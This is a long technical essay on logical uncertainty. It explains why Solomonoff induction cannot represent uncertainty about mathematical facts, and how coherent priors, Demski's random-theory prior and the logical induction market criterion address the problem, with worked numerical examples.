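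Her answer of 10% seems right, and neither of M's results accounts for it. The digit is computable, so her doubt doesn't come from the limits of computability that make the halting list hard. After learning π, M would be almost certain of the correct digit, while she is still unsure. M may give a digit about 10% early on, when it has seen little data, but that probability reflects uncertainty about which program is printing the digits. She knows exactly which number the question is about but lacks the time to compute the digit, and the definition of M has no term for computation time.

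The problem also differs in form, because M's forecasts change when new data arrive, whereas Good's chess player revises hers between moves, without any new data.

### Putting a limit on running time

An obvious remedy is to limit how long the programs run. The standard approximation to M already does this, because at any stage it has run each program for only finitely many steps, but it treats a program that is still computing its next bit as if it would never output one. On the original toy machine, suppose the data so far are 01 and program 110, which has half the weight of program 10, is still computing its third bit. After normalising, the approximation gives a 0 probability 1. A reasoner who knew that 110 was still running might split its weight equally between the two possible bits, which would give a 0 probability 5/6.

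Hutter designed AIXItl as a computable version of the agent AIXI. It considers only programs of length at most l that take at most time t for each action.

1. Before acting, AIXItl searches all proofs up to a fixed length. It keeps each program of at most l bits for which it finds a proof that the program never overestimates its own future reward.
2. In every round, each of these programs has t steps to propose an action and state how much reward it guarantees.
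3. AIXItl takes the action with the highest guarantee.

With l = 100 there could be about 10^30 programs to run in each round, but AIXItl is computable, and Hutter proved that it does at least as well as any program within the limits that comes with such a proof. But the need for proof is a handicap on the question about π. Suppose AIXItl can choose between a certain reward of 0.05 and a ticket that pays 1 if the googolth digit is a 7. If the chance of a 7 is taken to be 10%, the ticket has an expected reward of 0.1 and is the better choice. However, a program overestimates if it guarantees more than the expected reward under Solomonoff's mixture. Once the mixture has learned that the ticket pays according to the true digit, that expected reward is close to 1 if the digit is a 7 and close to 0 if it isn't. A program therefore needs a proof that the digit is a 7 to guarantee 0.1 for the ticket.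 Without one, it can guarantee almost nothing, so AIXItl takes the 0.05.

Schmidhuber's *speed prior* gives less weight to slow programs. In a simplified form, it divides a program's weight by the number of steps the program takes to print the data, so a program that takes a million steps loses a further 20 bits. The penalty is mild. Suppose a 500-bit program needs n² steps to print n digits of π. The speed prior's total loss on the first million digits is then at most about 540 bits, compared with 3.3 million for a predictor that always gives each possible digit a 10% chance. So the speed prior also comes to assign almost all its probability to the correct digit in nearly every position, and anyone who calculated such a forecast would have calculated the digit. The penalty is an assumption about the world, that whatever produces our data is probably fast, and it doesn't limit what the predictor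 knows about a program's output.

A weighted mixture of predictors, each limited to a fixed number of steps per forecast, comes closer to representing uncertainty about mathematics. Suppose the questions are about digits of π at scattered, distant places, and someone with a much faster computer reveals each answer afterwards. One quick predictor in the mixture always assigns a probability of 10%. By the regret bound, the mixture's total loss exceeds that predictor's by at most a constant. If no other quick predictor can do better, 10% is about the best forecast the mixture can make. The forecast then reflects a lack of time to compute the digits, which is the right reason for it.

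But the guarantee covers only questions whose answers are eventually revealed, and the googolth digit of π never will be. It also doesn't require the forecasts to be consistent with each other. Let program B be a copy of program A with one extra instruction that swaps a final 0 and a final 1. Before any answers come in, the mixture may give a probability of 0.9 both to "A prints 0" and to "B prints 0". Someone who buys a ticket on each statement at those prices, where a ticket pays 1 if its statement is true, spends 1.8 and gets back exactly 1, as anybody who reads the two programs can see. The regret bound only limits the total loss from such mistakes once the answers are known. A reasoner who noticed the extra instruction should correct the two probabilities straight away, and to do that she needs rules relating the probabilities of different statements.

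### The argument for a separate theory

The case for a theory of logical uncertainty alongside Solomonoff induction can be put as follows.

1. Reasoners with limited time often have to act before they can work out what follows from things they know, and some probabilities for the unknown consequences are better than others.
2. M's probabilities express uncertainty about which program produces the data. For a known program with known input, M allows no uncertainty about the output.
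3. Feeding mathematical facts to M as data does not change this, because M predicts them as well as it does only by using the results of calculations that the reasoner cannot carry out.
4. Limiting the programs' running time produces other forecasts, but M supplies no standard by which to call them good. By M's standard, 10% for a digit of π is simply an error.
5. So the standard for such probabilities has to come from somewhere else.

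The claim that some of these probabilities are better than others is the easiest to doubt, since each statement is either true or false. But mathematicians seem to act on it when they choose which conjectures to work on, partly by how likely they think each one is to be true. Doron Zeilberger has predicted "semi-rigorous" mathematics, in which authors would publish a result with a probability and an estimate of what full certainty would cost. MacFie, who has modeled fair bets on unproven statements, thinks some subjectivity in such probabilities is unavoidable. That would be a reason to expect several acceptable answers to many questions, but not to accept a probability of 90% for each of the ten possible values of a digit.

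A defender of M could reply that the need for such probabilities is temporary and shrinks as computers get faster. For any single question this is often true. In 1949 the ENIAC computer calculated about 2,000 digits of π, and the right probability for each possible value of the billionth digit was then 10%. By 1989 David and Gregory Chudnovsky had computed that digit.

But making a predictor faster does not remove this need. For any predictor that spends at most a billion steps on a forecast, one can write a program that runs the predictor on the question "will this program print 1?" and then prints 0 or 1, whichever the predictor rated less likely. The program needs only a little more than a billion steps, yet the predictor gives its output a probability of at most 1/2. A predictor with a trillion steps can predict that program's output, but it fails in the same way on a program that takes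 slightly more than a trillion steps. This is Putnam's construction with running time in place of computability.

Giving an agent more computing power also makes the world it belongs to correspondingly harder to compute. Soares and Fallenstein consider an agent that builds a more intelligent successor. The agent can't check in advance what the successor would do in every situation, because if it could, the successor would not be any smarter. They argue more generally that an agent that is part of the world it reasons about is bound to be logically uncertain, since a complete calculation of that world would have to include the agent's own calculation.

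The defender can still claim that M is correct for a reasoner with *no* limits, and that the rest of us should come as close to it as we can. Pettigrew accepts something like the first half, since he thinks logical omniscience is still required of ideal agents without limits on computation or memory. Dogramaci thinks it is indefensible to demand omniscience even of an ideally rational person, whatever "ideally" means.

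Whoever is right about ideal agents, trying to approximate them is bad advice in this case. An unlimited reasoner would be certain of the googolth digit of π. Someone who copied this certainty without doing the calculation would have to guess, and might assign 99% to one digit and divide the remaining 1% among the other nine. She would be right about one time in ten. Her average logarithmic loss would be about 8.8 bits, compared with 3.3 for someone who assigns 10% to each digit.

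## Coherent probabilities for mathematical statements

The rules of logic connect the probabilities of different statements. In 1964 Gaifman worked out how to assign a probability to every sentence of a formal language. One such language is the language of arithmetic, which can express claims like "program A prints 0" and "every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes". Much of the later work on logical uncertainty builds on this idea.

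### What coherence requires

We first fix some axioms, such as those of Peano arithmetic, the standard first-order theory of the whole numbers. Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues (2016), in *Inductive Coherence*, call an assignment P of probabilities to sentences *coherent* if it meets these conditions:

- If the axioms prove φ, then P(φ) = 1.
- If the axioms prove that φ and ψ are not both true, then P(φ or ψ) = P(φ) + P(ψ).

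It follows that P(not φ) = 1 − P(φ), and that P(φ) ≤ P(ψ) whenever the axioms prove that φ implies ψ. If φ has probability 0.6 and ψ has probability 0.7, the probability that both are true must be between 0.3 and 0.6. If B is a copy of A changed to print 1 when A prints 0 and 0 when A prints 1, coherence also rules out giving probability 0.9 to both "A prints 0" and "B prints 0".

But coherence requires much more than this. If program A halts, a record of its run is a proof of what it prints, so a coherent assignment gives every statement about its output a probability of 0 or 1. Goldbach's conjecture must have probability 0 if it is false, because a counterexample would refute it, and probability 1 if the axioms prove it. A coherent assignment can give it 0.9 only if it is true but unprovable, so a mathematician who gives it 0.9 because she expects a proof is incoherent if a proof exists.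 Garrabrant and colleagues therefore describe coherence as the state a reasoner could reach after thinking forever.

### Distributions over complete theories

A *complete theory* is a consistent set of sentences that contains the axioms and, for every sentence of the language, either that sentence or its negation. Gaifman showed that every coherent assignment corresponds to a probability distribution over complete theories, where P(φ) is the probability that a theory drawn from the distribution contains φ.

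Suppose that φ has probability 0.6, ψ has 0.7, and the two together have 0.5. This fixes the probability of every way of settling the two sentences:

| | ψ true | ψ false |
|---|---|---|
| φ true | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| φ false | 0.2 | 0.2 |

A third sentence splits each of these four cases in two, and any case that contradicts the axioms gets probability 0. Continuing through all the sentences of the language produces a distribution over complete theories.

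If we write 1 for each true sentence and 0 for each false one, a complete theory becomes an infinite sequence of bits, and a coherent assignment becomes a measure on such sequences. If we give M the bits for the sentences we know to be true and use it to predict the rest, it will still give some probability to the negations of sentences that follow from what we know. Demski's *Logical Prior Probability* (2012) explains that M fails here because nothing in it connects the bits with the sentences they stand for.

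### Demski's random theories

Demski's own prior builds a theory at random, one sentence at a time:

1. Start with the axioms, or with no sentences at all.
2. Draw a sentence at random, with short sentences more likely than long ones.
3. Discard the sentence if it contradicts the theory so far. Otherwise add it.
4. Go back to step 2, and continue forever.

The prior probability of φ is the probability that φ ends up in the theory. Hahn's *Scientific Induction in Probabilistic Mathematics* restates the process with weights of 2^(−length), so each extra bit halves a sentence's weight.

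For a small example, suppose the axioms rule out φ and ψ both being true. The process draws φ or ψ with probability 1/3 each, and their negations, which are one bit longer, with probability 1/6 each. The theory will contain φ if φ comes first, or if "not ψ" comes first and φ then arrives before "not φ". So

P(φ) = 1/3 + 1/6 × 2/3 = 4/9.

By symmetry P(ψ) is also 4/9, and the remaining 1/9 is the probability that neither φ nor ψ is true. Although "not φ" is longer than φ, it has a higher probability, 5/9, because ψ implies "not φ".

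The result is always coherent. A provable sentence never contradicts the theory, so with probability 1 the process eventually draws and adds it. Once a sentence is in the theory, the process can no longer add its negation.

This prior closely resembles Solomonoff's. Both draw hypotheses at random, favour short ones, and drop any that contradict the data (in Solomonoff's prior) or earlier sentences (in this one). Any sentence consistent with the axioms has a prior probability at least as high as its chance of being drawn first, which is about 2^(−length), much as M gives every law on its list a weight of at least about 2^(−K). But a program in M's mixture has to account for all the data, whereas a sentence can restrict part of a theory and leave the rest open.

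To compare the two as predictors, Demski encodes bit sequences in first-order logic and takes the probability of the sentence "the sequence begins with x". Demski conjectures that the resulting predictor is equivalent to a broader version of M, whose programs may print bits in any order and are excluded if they contradict themselves. This equivalence is looser than the one between two universal machines because it allows one predictor's total loss to be a fixed multiple of the other's, plus a constant. The multiple is needed because a sentence that describes a program may use several bits for each bit of the program. If it used five, a 40-bit program would have a weight of 2^(−200) instead of 2^(−40).

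No algorithm can carry out step 3 exactly, because none can decide whether any given theory is consistent. Demski's approximation builds many theories, searches each for contradictions for a limited time, and calculates the fraction that contain φ. As the time limit rises, this fraction converges to P(φ), so Demski's prior, like M's forecasts, is limit computable.

### Confirming universal statements

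Demski points out that, under the prior, the probability of a universal statement need not approach 1 as we check more of its instances, although one might want it to.

If the axioms of arithmetic are consistent, the machine discussed earlier that searches them for a contradiction never halts, but by Gödel's theorem the axioms can't prove this. "It halts" is therefore consistent with the axioms, and Demski's prior gives it a positive probability. Running the machine for a million steps doesn't lower that probability, because the axioms prove what happens in those steps and the prior already reflects those proofs.

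*Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* (Hutter, Ng and colleagues, 2012) gives the conditions under which a prior avoids this problem. It uses higher-order logic, which can also express statements about sets and functions.

- *The Gaifman condition.* The probability of "φ(x) for every x" is the limit of the probability that φ(0), φ(1), …, φ(n) are all true, as n grows.
- *The Cournot condition.* Every sentence that is true in some separating model has a positive probability.

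A model is a mathematical structure that makes each sentence true or false. In arithmetic, a *separating* model is roughly one in which any property that fails for some number also fails for a number the language can name, such as 0 or 17. This excludes models in which the machine halts only after an extra "number" of steps, larger than every ordinary number.

Hutter and colleagues proved that a prior can confirm every universal statement that has a separating model exactly when it meets both conditions. By the definition of conditional probability,

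P(all instances | the first n instances) = P(all instances) / P(the first n instances).

Suppose the universal statement has probability 0.1. Under the Gaifman condition, the denominator falls towards 0.1 as n grows, and the ratio approaches 1. If the prior also gave 0.05 to models in which the statement fails only at an extra number, the denominator would never fall below 0.15, and the ratio would never exceed 2/3. The Cournot condition ensures that the numerator isn't zero.

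They also showed how to construct such a prior:

1. List all the sentences that have a separating model.
2. For each sentence on the list, choose one separating model in which it is true.
3. Give the ith model a weight of 1/(i(i + 1)). The weights 1/2, 1/6, 1/12, … add up to 1.
4. Let P(φ) be the total weight of the chosen models in which φ is true.

This proves that the prior exists, but no algorithm can produce the list. For arithmetic, the Gaifman condition also requires a stronger omniscience than coherence does. Suppose that a program never halts and that P assigns probability 1 to the axioms. For each step, the axioms prove that the program is still running, so P assigns probability 1 to that too. The Gaifman condition then requires P to assign probability 1 to the statement that the program never halts, even if the axioms can't prove it. Repeating the argument for each further quantifier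 shows that P must assign probability 1 to every truth of arithmetic. Uncertainty remains only about matters that the axioms of arithmetic don't settle in this way, such as whether all ravens are black.

### Why no algorithm can be coherent

Suppose an algorithm could compute a coherent assignment P that is certain of the axioms of arithmetic. For any sentence φ, we could then compute P(φ) to within 1/4 and label φ "yes" if the result is above 1/2 and "no" otherwise. This procedure would label every provable sentence "yes" and every refutable one "no".

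We can write a program D that looks up the label of the sentence "D prints 1" and does the opposite, printing 0 for "yes" and 1 for "no". Since D halts, the axioms prove which digit it prints, so the label is wrong either way and no such algorithm can exist.

A reflective oracle avoids a similar problem by giving a probability of 1/2, but that doesn't work here because D's output is provable, and coherence requires certainty about provable facts. An algorithm can at best produce a sequence of assignments P₁, P₂, P₃, … that converges to a coherent one, as Demski's approximation does.

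### The result of Sawin and Demski

Will Sawin and Demski found a limit on what such a series can learn. Their result concerns two levels of the arithmetical hierarchy: Π1 statements about every step of a computation, such as "program p never halts", and Π2 statements, such as "program p halts on every input".

Sawin and Demski's July 2013 report came out of a Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) workshop, and MIRI released it in 2014. They proved that if an agent's probability for a true Π1 statement converges to 1 as it sees more and more examples, and its probabilities have some plausible coherence properties, then some short true Π2 statements get arbitrarily low limiting probabilities. According to the abstract in MIRI's *New report* (2014), the convergence to 1 might seem reasonable.

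An argument for assignments that an algorithm can approximate runs as follows.

1. Suppose that every true Π1 statement has a limiting probability of 1.
2. If "p halts on every input" is false, there is some input on which p never halts. The statement that p never halts on this input is a true Π1 statement, so it has probability 1, and by coherence "p halts on every input" has probability 0.
3. Suppose that every true Π2 statement had a limiting probability of at least 1/100. We could then tell true ones from false ones by watching whether the algorithm's guesses settle above or below 1/200.
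4. This would be a limit-computable way to decide whether a program halts on every input, and there is none. Some true Π2 statements must therefore have a limiting probability below 1/100.

The argument also works if we replace 1/100 with any positive bound computable from the statement, such as 2^(−length). Demski's prior gives every consistent sentence roughly that much probability, so it must assign some true Π1 statements a probability below 1.

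A comment on *Some MIRI Workshop Stuff* states a stronger conclusion, that some true Π2 statements get probability 0. The Cournot condition rules this out because it requires every truth of arithmetic to have positive probability. *Logical Induction* cites Sawin and Demski's result to show that no algorithm can approximate the prior of Hutter and colleagues.

| | Demski's prior | The prior of Hutter and colleagues |
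|---|---|---|
| Gives every consistent sentence a positive probability | Yes | No |
| Is certain of every true Π1 statement, given the axioms | No | Yes |
| An algorithm can approximate it | Yes | No |

### Updating on proofs

A reasoner who can't be coherent from the start has to change her probabilities as she finds proofs. The obvious method is to condition on each new theorem, but this can go wrong if someone else chooses the theorems.

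Suppose a reasoner assigns probability 1/2 to each of two statements, φ and ψ, that look unrelated. She then learns that φ implies ψ, which rules out the case where φ is true and ψ is false. The probability of φ drops to 1/3 and that of ψ rises to 2/3. If she learns that φ also implies a second, unrelated-looking statement, φ drops to 1/5, and after ten such theorems it is about 1/1,000. *All Mathematicians are Trollable* shows more generally that someone who selects which theorems to prove can push a computable reasoner's probabilities up or down. It compares this to how learning of the Banach–Tarski paradox, in which a ball is cut into a few pieces and reassembled into two balls of the same size, may lower someone's belief in the axiom of choice.

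*An Untrollable Mathematician* describes how Sam Eisenstat later avoided this. His version of Demski's prior discards a sentence only if it contradicts the others by propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or" and "not". With a suitable Bayesian update, its probabilities resist this manipulation and still converge to a coherent assignment.

### Patterns that outrun proofs

Convergence alone is a weak requirement. An algorithm could assign absurd probabilities to a program's output until it had run the program, then switch to the right answer, and still converge to a coherent assignment. Garrabrant and colleagues wanted an algorithm that could recognise patterns among statements before it could prove or refute them individually.

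Their conditions apply to lists of sentences that a program can print quickly, reaching the nth sentence in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of n. They call a series of assignments P₁, P₂, P₃, … *inductively coherent* if:

- the probability it gives to a contradiction converges to 0;
- Pₙ(φₙ) converges whenever each sentence on a quickly printed list provably implies the next;
- Pₙ(φₙ) + Pₙ(ψₙ) + Pₙ(χₙ) converges to 1 for any three quickly printed lists such that, for each n, exactly one of φₙ, ψₙ and χₙ is provably true.

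For example, let f be a slow program, and let the nth sentences on the three lists be that f(n) is 0, that f(n) is 1, and that f(n) is neither or never finishes. The axioms prove that exactly one of these is true, even if they don't determine which. The sum of the three probabilities must converge to 1, even if f(n) takes too long to finish by stage n. If a program quickly prints a list of theorems, their probabilities Pₙ(φₙ) must also converge to 1, even if the lengths of their shortest proofs grow faster than exponentially. The guarantee limits the stage by which the algorithm learns these patterns, but calculating the probabilities at stage n may itself take exponential time or longer.

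To meet these conditions, Garrabrant and colleagues changed Demski's prior so that it draws programs instead of sentences. At stage n, the procedure is roughly this:

1. Feed 2^n random inputs to a universal machine, run each for 2^n steps, and read the output as a list of sentences.
2. Take the lists in order. Accept each one unless a search through proofs of up to length 2^n exposes a conflict with the axioms or with the lists already accepted.
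3. Let Pₙ(φ) be the probability that φ is among the accepted sentences.

Suppose a 50-bit program quickly prints a list of theorems. Once n is well above 50, one of the inputs almost certainly begins with that program. If the search also runs long enough to remove the false lists that came before it, the procedure accepts every theorem the program has printed, without finding their proofs.

This change also makes the weights more like Solomonoff's, since they now depend on the lengths of programs. *Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty* notes that the modified prior can give positive probability to some infinite lists of sentences, while the original adds only one sentence at a time. However, *A Problem with the Modified Demski Prior* argues that the modified prior doesn't inherit Solomonoff induction's good performance on empirical data, though it admits a gap in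 the proof.

### The right frequency for an unknown digit

Inductive coherence doesn't determine what probability to give each possible value of a distant digit of π. For each n, exactly one digit from 0 to 9 is at position 10^n, so the sum of the ten probabilities must approach 1. But no one had ruled out an inductively coherent algorithm that gives 91% to the digit 7 and 1% to each of the others.

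Demski's original prior can give statements the wrong probabilities even when it is conditioned on the correct frequency of true ones. In an example from Hahn, which develops a point by the researcher Paul Christiano, the prior is conditioned on exactly 90% of 10^100 logically unrelated statements being true. The process in effect flips a fair coin for each statement it reaches. After about 2 × 10^99 statements it has made 10^99 of them false, which is all the condition allows, so the rest must be true. If it reached the statements in a random order, each would have the correct probability of 0.2 × 1/2 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.9. But it tends to reach short statements first, so it gives them a probability of about 1/2 and in effect concentrates the false statements among them.

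Other methods learn frequencies from the answers to earlier questions. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues developed one that finds lists of statements whose truth values are indistinguishable from random, and learns how often such statements are true. Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor (2016), in *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays*, treat the problem as forecasting with delayed feedback. The forecaster sees the results of small computations and predicts the results of large ones, which may arrive arbitrarily late.

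These delays undermine the usual guarantees. If a thousand questions depend on one unfinished calculation, a forecaster that is wrong about its result can make a thousand bad forecasts before any of them can be checked. Garrabrant and colleagues showed that even an optimal forecaster's average regret might not go to zero. Their algorithm therefore scores forecasters on sparse, independent subsequences of their predictions. Its forecasts converge to the best possible forecasts in the random settings they mainly study, but their bounds on how long this takes are very weak.

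In 2016, MIRI's *New papers dividing logical uncertainty into two subproblems* reported that its researchers could now design an algorithm whose probabilities respected logical relations between statements, or one that gave sensible frequencies, such as a 10% chance that an unknown digit is a 7, but had found it difficult to do both at once. The first method, inductive coherence, came from attempts to combine logic with probability. The second came from online machine learning, and neither seemed to help with the other's problem. Later that year, *Logical Induction* obtained both properties from a single condition on betting.

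## Logical induction as a computable theory of mathematical uncertainty

Scott Garrabrant and four co-authors reached that condition by weakening the sure-loss argument. That argument counts Ann as irrational if anyone at all could be certain to profit from her prices, whereas *Logical Induction* counts only profits that a fast algorithm could make.

### Prices, theorems and traders

The reasoner's probabilities are prices in an imaginary market. On each day n = 1, 2, 3, …, the reasoner posts a price between 0 and 1 for every sentence of a formal language, such as the language of arithmetic. A share in a sentence pays 1 if the sentence is true. Meanwhile, a theorem prover derives theorems from some axioms and adds them to a list. On day n the list might contain every theorem with a proof of at most n symbols.

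Traders are programs that buy and sell shares at the posted prices. They must run in *polynomial time*, meaning the number of steps a trader takes to choose its trades for day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

Many shares stay unsettled for a long time, so their value is defined relative to a *world*, which marks every sentence as true or false. A world is plausible on day n if it obeys the rules for "and", "or" and "not" and marks every theorem listed by that day as true. In each plausible world, a trader's holdings are worth its cash plus 1 for every share it owns in a sentence that the world marks true, minus 1 for every such share it has sold. The trader *exploits* the market if these values, taken over all days and all plausible worlds, are bounded below but not above. A *logical inductor* is a computable sequence of prices that no polynomial-time trader exploits.

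A trader can profit under this definition from bets on sentences that are never settled. Suppose the axioms prove "φ or ψ" but settle neither φ nor ψ. A trader buys 10 shares in φ at 0.20 and 10 in ψ at 0.30, for a total of 5. Once "φ or ψ" is on the list, at least one of the two sentences is true in every plausible world, so the shares are worth at least 10 and the trader is at least 5 ahead.

### A trader that bets on digits of π

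Inductive coherence did not rule out an algorithm that gives a distant digit of π a 91% chance of being a 7 and a 1% chance of being each other digit. Treated as prices, these ten probabilities add up to 1, so nobody can make a riskless profit by trading all ten. But a trader could use the following strategy if the market posted these prices every day, with day n's prices applying to the digit at position 10^n.

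1. If it has no unsettled share, it sells one share in "the digit at position 10^n is a 7" and receives 0.91.
2. It waits, perhaps for a very long time, until someone has calculated the digit. It then pays out 1 if the digit is a 7 and nothing otherwise.
3. It goes back to step 1.

If 10 of its first 100 sales involve a 7, the trader receives 91 and pays out 10, for a profit of 81. It never risks more than 0.09 on an unsettled share. As long as 7s make up a tenth of the digits it bets on in the long run, its profits grow without limit while its losses stay bounded, so the prices fail the criterion.

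A more careful trader sells nothing at a price of 0.11 or less, a whole share at 0.12 or more, and a proportionate part of a share in between. It still gains at least 0.01 on average for every share it sells, so it would exploit the market if the price were above 0.12 on infinitely many days. The price must therefore stay at or below 0.12 from some day onwards. Another trader, with thresholds of 0.101 and 0.102, lowers this bound to 0.102. The thresholds can be set as close to 0.10 as we like, and traders that buy at low prices give similar bounds from below, so the price on day n of the statement about the nth digit must converge to 0.10.

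This argument assumes that no fast rule, even one that uses the market's prices, can pick out a subsequence of these positions where the frequency of 7s differs from one in ten. Nobody has proved this for π. If such a rule exists, a trader can use it, and the prices must reflect that pattern instead.

The trader also has to check when its bets are settled. Checking the theorem prover's list might take too long, so the trader spends a limited number of steps on this each day. It may detect a settlement late, but this only delays its next bet. It keeps at most one share unsettled, so it cannot be ruined by having a thousand bets depend on one unfinished calculation.

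### How the algorithm sets prices

*Logical Induction* proves that a logical inductor exists for any axioms that a program can list, by giving an algorithm that produces one. The algorithm simulates every trader and sets prices based on their trades, which is circular because the trades also depend on the prices.

Each trader's strategy must therefore be a formula that gives the number of shares to buy or sell as a continuous function of the prices so far, including today's. Without continuity, there might be no workable prices. For example, a sentence might be true exactly when its own price today is below 0.5. A trader that bought a share at any price below 0.5 and sold one at any other price would be right whatever the price was. A continuous strategy that buys at some prices and sells at others must do neither at some price in between.

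On day n, the algorithm does the following:

1. **List the traders.** It goes through all pairs of a Turing machine and a polynomial. It runs the kth machine for as many steps as its polynomial allows, and uses the output as the kth trader's strategy if it is a valid one. Otherwise that trader does nothing today. Every polynomial-time trader is somewhere on this list, and on day n the algorithm uses the first n.
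2. **Give them budgets.** It makes a copy of each trader for every budget b = 1, 2, 3, …, and scales down the copy's trades so that it cannot lose more than b in any plausible world.
3. **Combine them.** It multiplies the trades of the copy with budget b of trader k by 2^(−k−b), and adds everything up to form one large trader.
4. **Find the prices.** It searches through possible sets of prices until it finds one at which the large trader gains at most 2^(−n) in any world.

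Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that the search ends. One can define a rule that raises the price of each sentence by the number of shares the large trader would buy at the current prices, or lowers it by the number it would sell, while keeping every price between 0 and 1. The theorem implies that a continuous rule of this kind leaves some set of prices unchanged. At those prices, the large trader buys only what costs 1 and sells only what costs 0, so it cannot profit in any world. The exact prices may be irrational, but rational prices close enough to them meet the target of 2^(−n).

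For instance, suppose only two traders trade shares in φ. At a price of p, the first buys (0.8 − p)/4 shares and the second buys (0.2 − p)/8, where a negative number means a sale. The total is zero at p = 0.6, where the first trader buys a twentieth of a share and the second sells a twentieth. This price is a weighted average of the two opinions, 0.8 and 0.2, with twice as much weight on the first.

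The large trader's gains over all days are less than 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1. All the budgeted copies together can lose at most 2 after scaling. If the copy of trader 3 with a budget of 2 gained more than 96, its share of the total, 1/32 of its gain, would exceed 3. The large trader would then gain more than 1, which is impossible, so the copy's gains never exceed 96. In general, the limit for trader k with a budget of b is 3 · 2^(k+b), which plays the same role as the regret bound for M. Since a trader that exploited the market would have a copy with unlimited gains, no trader on the list exploits it.

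### What follows from the criterion

Most theorems in *Logical Induction* have proofs of the same form. If the prices lacked some desirable property, a trader could make money from the flaw, so the prices must have the property.

The price of each sentence converges, because otherwise a trader could keep profiting by buying it when its price was low and selling it when its price was high. The limiting prices, P∞, are coherent. For example, if the axioms rule out φ and ψ both being true, but the price of "φ or ψ" stays below the sum of the prices of φ and ψ, a trader can profit every day by selling φ and ψ and buying "φ or ψ".

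#### Patterns without proofs

A logical inductor is inductively coherent, so it too eventually assigns probabilities near 1 to theorems on a quickly printed list before their proofs are found. It also learns any linear relation between the truth values of sentences. If a program quickly prints sets of seven statements, and exactly three in each set are true, the probabilities it assigns to the seven eventually add up to about 3, even before anyone knows which three are true.

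The theorems also cover programs that never halt but that the axioms cannot prove never halt. If a program quickly prints a list of programs that never halt, then for any computable time limit f(n), however fast it grows, the price on day n of "the nth program halts within f(n) steps" converges to 0. For each program whose halting the axioms leave undecided, the price of "this program eventually halts" stays above 0.

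#### Calibration

Suppose a program can quickly print a list of statements, the market gives infinitely many of them a price of about 0.8, and the axioms prove or disprove each of those. If the proportion of these statements that are true approaches a limit, that limit is about 0.8. Kusum's reflective form of Solomonoff induction has a similar property.

The condition about a limit is necessary. *Logical Induction* describes a list of statements in blocks of 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. The statements in each block are all true if one distant digit of π is even, and all false if it is odd. A reasoner who cannot predict these digits should price each statement at 0.5. But at the end of a large block, nearly all of the statements so far may be true, or nearly all false, so the reasoner will look badly calibrated without having made a mistake. On such lists, the theorem guarantees only that the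 record keeps returning to the right proportion.

#### Beliefs about its own beliefs

Arithmetic can describe computations, so some sentences are about the market itself, such as "the price of φ today is above 0.7". A logical inductor whose current prices are described by a quickly generated list of such sentences eventually assigns prices near 1 to the true ones and near 0 to the false ones, except when the price described is very close to the threshold.

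Suppose the nth sentence in a self-referential sequence states that its own price on day n is below 0.8. The sentence is false if its price is near 1 and true if its price is near 0. The prices converge to 0.8, becoming so close to it that no fast trader can determine on which side they fall. A reflective oracle handles a similar case by answering at random. In the market, the price is a definite number and the sentence is either true or false, but fast traders can do no better than treat it as an event with a probability of 80%.

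A logical inductor's current prices also come to approximate the prices it expects on any given later day. Otherwise, a trader could profit by buying before a predictable rise and selling afterward.

### How a logical inductor compares with M

M assigns probabilities to strings of data, while a logical inductor assigns them to sentences, so comparing the two requires sentences about data. *Logical Induction* adds new symbols b₁, b₂, b₃, … that the axioms do not constrain, and treats them as the bits of a sequence. P∞(x) is then the limiting price of the sentence that the sequence begins with x. For instance, P∞(011) is the limiting price of "not b₁, and b₂, and b₃".

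#### Dominance over M

The first theorem is that P∞ dominates M. There is a constant C > 0 such that

P∞(x) ≥ C · M(x) for every string x.

Because P∞ dominates M with constant C, its total log loss on any data exceeds M's by at most log₂(1/C) bits. P∞ therefore shares M's guarantees, including convergence on every computable source, but with a larger constant in the error bounds.

A simpler theorem shows how the proof works. If the axioms cannot refute φ, the limiting price of φ is above 0. If the limit were 0, a trader could buy one share when the price fell below 1/2, another when it fell below 1/4, another below 1/8, and so on. It would spend less than 1 in total, but the number of shares it owned would grow without bound. Because φ is always true in some plausible world, the shares' possible value would also grow without bound.

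For M, the traders buy shares in strings whose prices are too low compared with the rising approximation to M. If P∞ did not dominate M, then for every k some trader could spend at most 1 on shares whose M-weighted average payout was at least k + 1. At least one sequence must pay as much as the average. The axioms don't constrain the new bits, so the theorem prover can never rule that sequence out, and the trader's possible profit is at least k.

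Dominating M is not much of an advance by itself, because the normalised version of M also dominates M, as does Schmidhuber's prior from machines that revise their output. Both are limit computable, like P∞. The second theorem, that M does not dominate P∞, is more informative about how P∞ differs from M.

#### Theories that M leaves out

The nth bit labels the nth sentence of arithmetic, with 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". A sequence of labels is *correct* if it labels every provable sentence "yes" and every refutable one "no". Many sequences are correct, because a correct sequence may label the undecidable sentences in any way. No algorithm can print a correct sequence, by the earlier argument about a program that looks up its own label and does the opposite.

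P∞ gives the set of correct sequences a positive probability. This follows from a theorem that P∞ gives positive probability to any consistent theory as a whole if a program can list its axioms, even if there are infinitely many. Here the axioms are "bₙ" for each provable sentence and "not bₙ" for each refutable one, and a program can list them by searching through proofs.

M assigns probability zero to the same set. The argument below adapts the one in *Logical Induction*, which uses a list of the programs that print 0 and those that print 1.

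1. Suppose M gave the correct sequences a total probability of r > 0.
2. We could then find a length k such that the k-bit beginnings of correct sequences have a total probability of at most 1.2r. There are finitely many of these strings, so a program can contain them all.
3. To label the nth sentence, the program approximates M from below on continuations of these strings until it has found a probability of at least 0.8r. It then picks the label with the larger share, which is at least 0.4r.
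4. If this label were wrong, at least 0.4r would belong to incorrect sequences. That would leave at most 0.8r for the correct ones, but they have r.
5. The program's labels are therefore always correct, which is impossible.

M gives zero probability to a set that has positive probability under P∞, so no constant multiple of M can stay above P∞. Each hypothesis in M's mixture must be a program because it has to predict the next bit, or at least give its probability. A logical inductor's prices can incorporate a theory as a list of sentences, without anyone working out what the theory implies about every bit.

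#### The aliens' box again

The same theorem applies to Dai's example of a box that supposedly solves the halting problem. Let bₙ be the box's answer about program n. The sentences "bₙ is true exactly when program n halts", for n = 1, 2, 3, …, are consistent with the axioms of arithmetic, and a program can list them. P∞ therefore assigns positive probability to the box being right about every program, which M cannot do.

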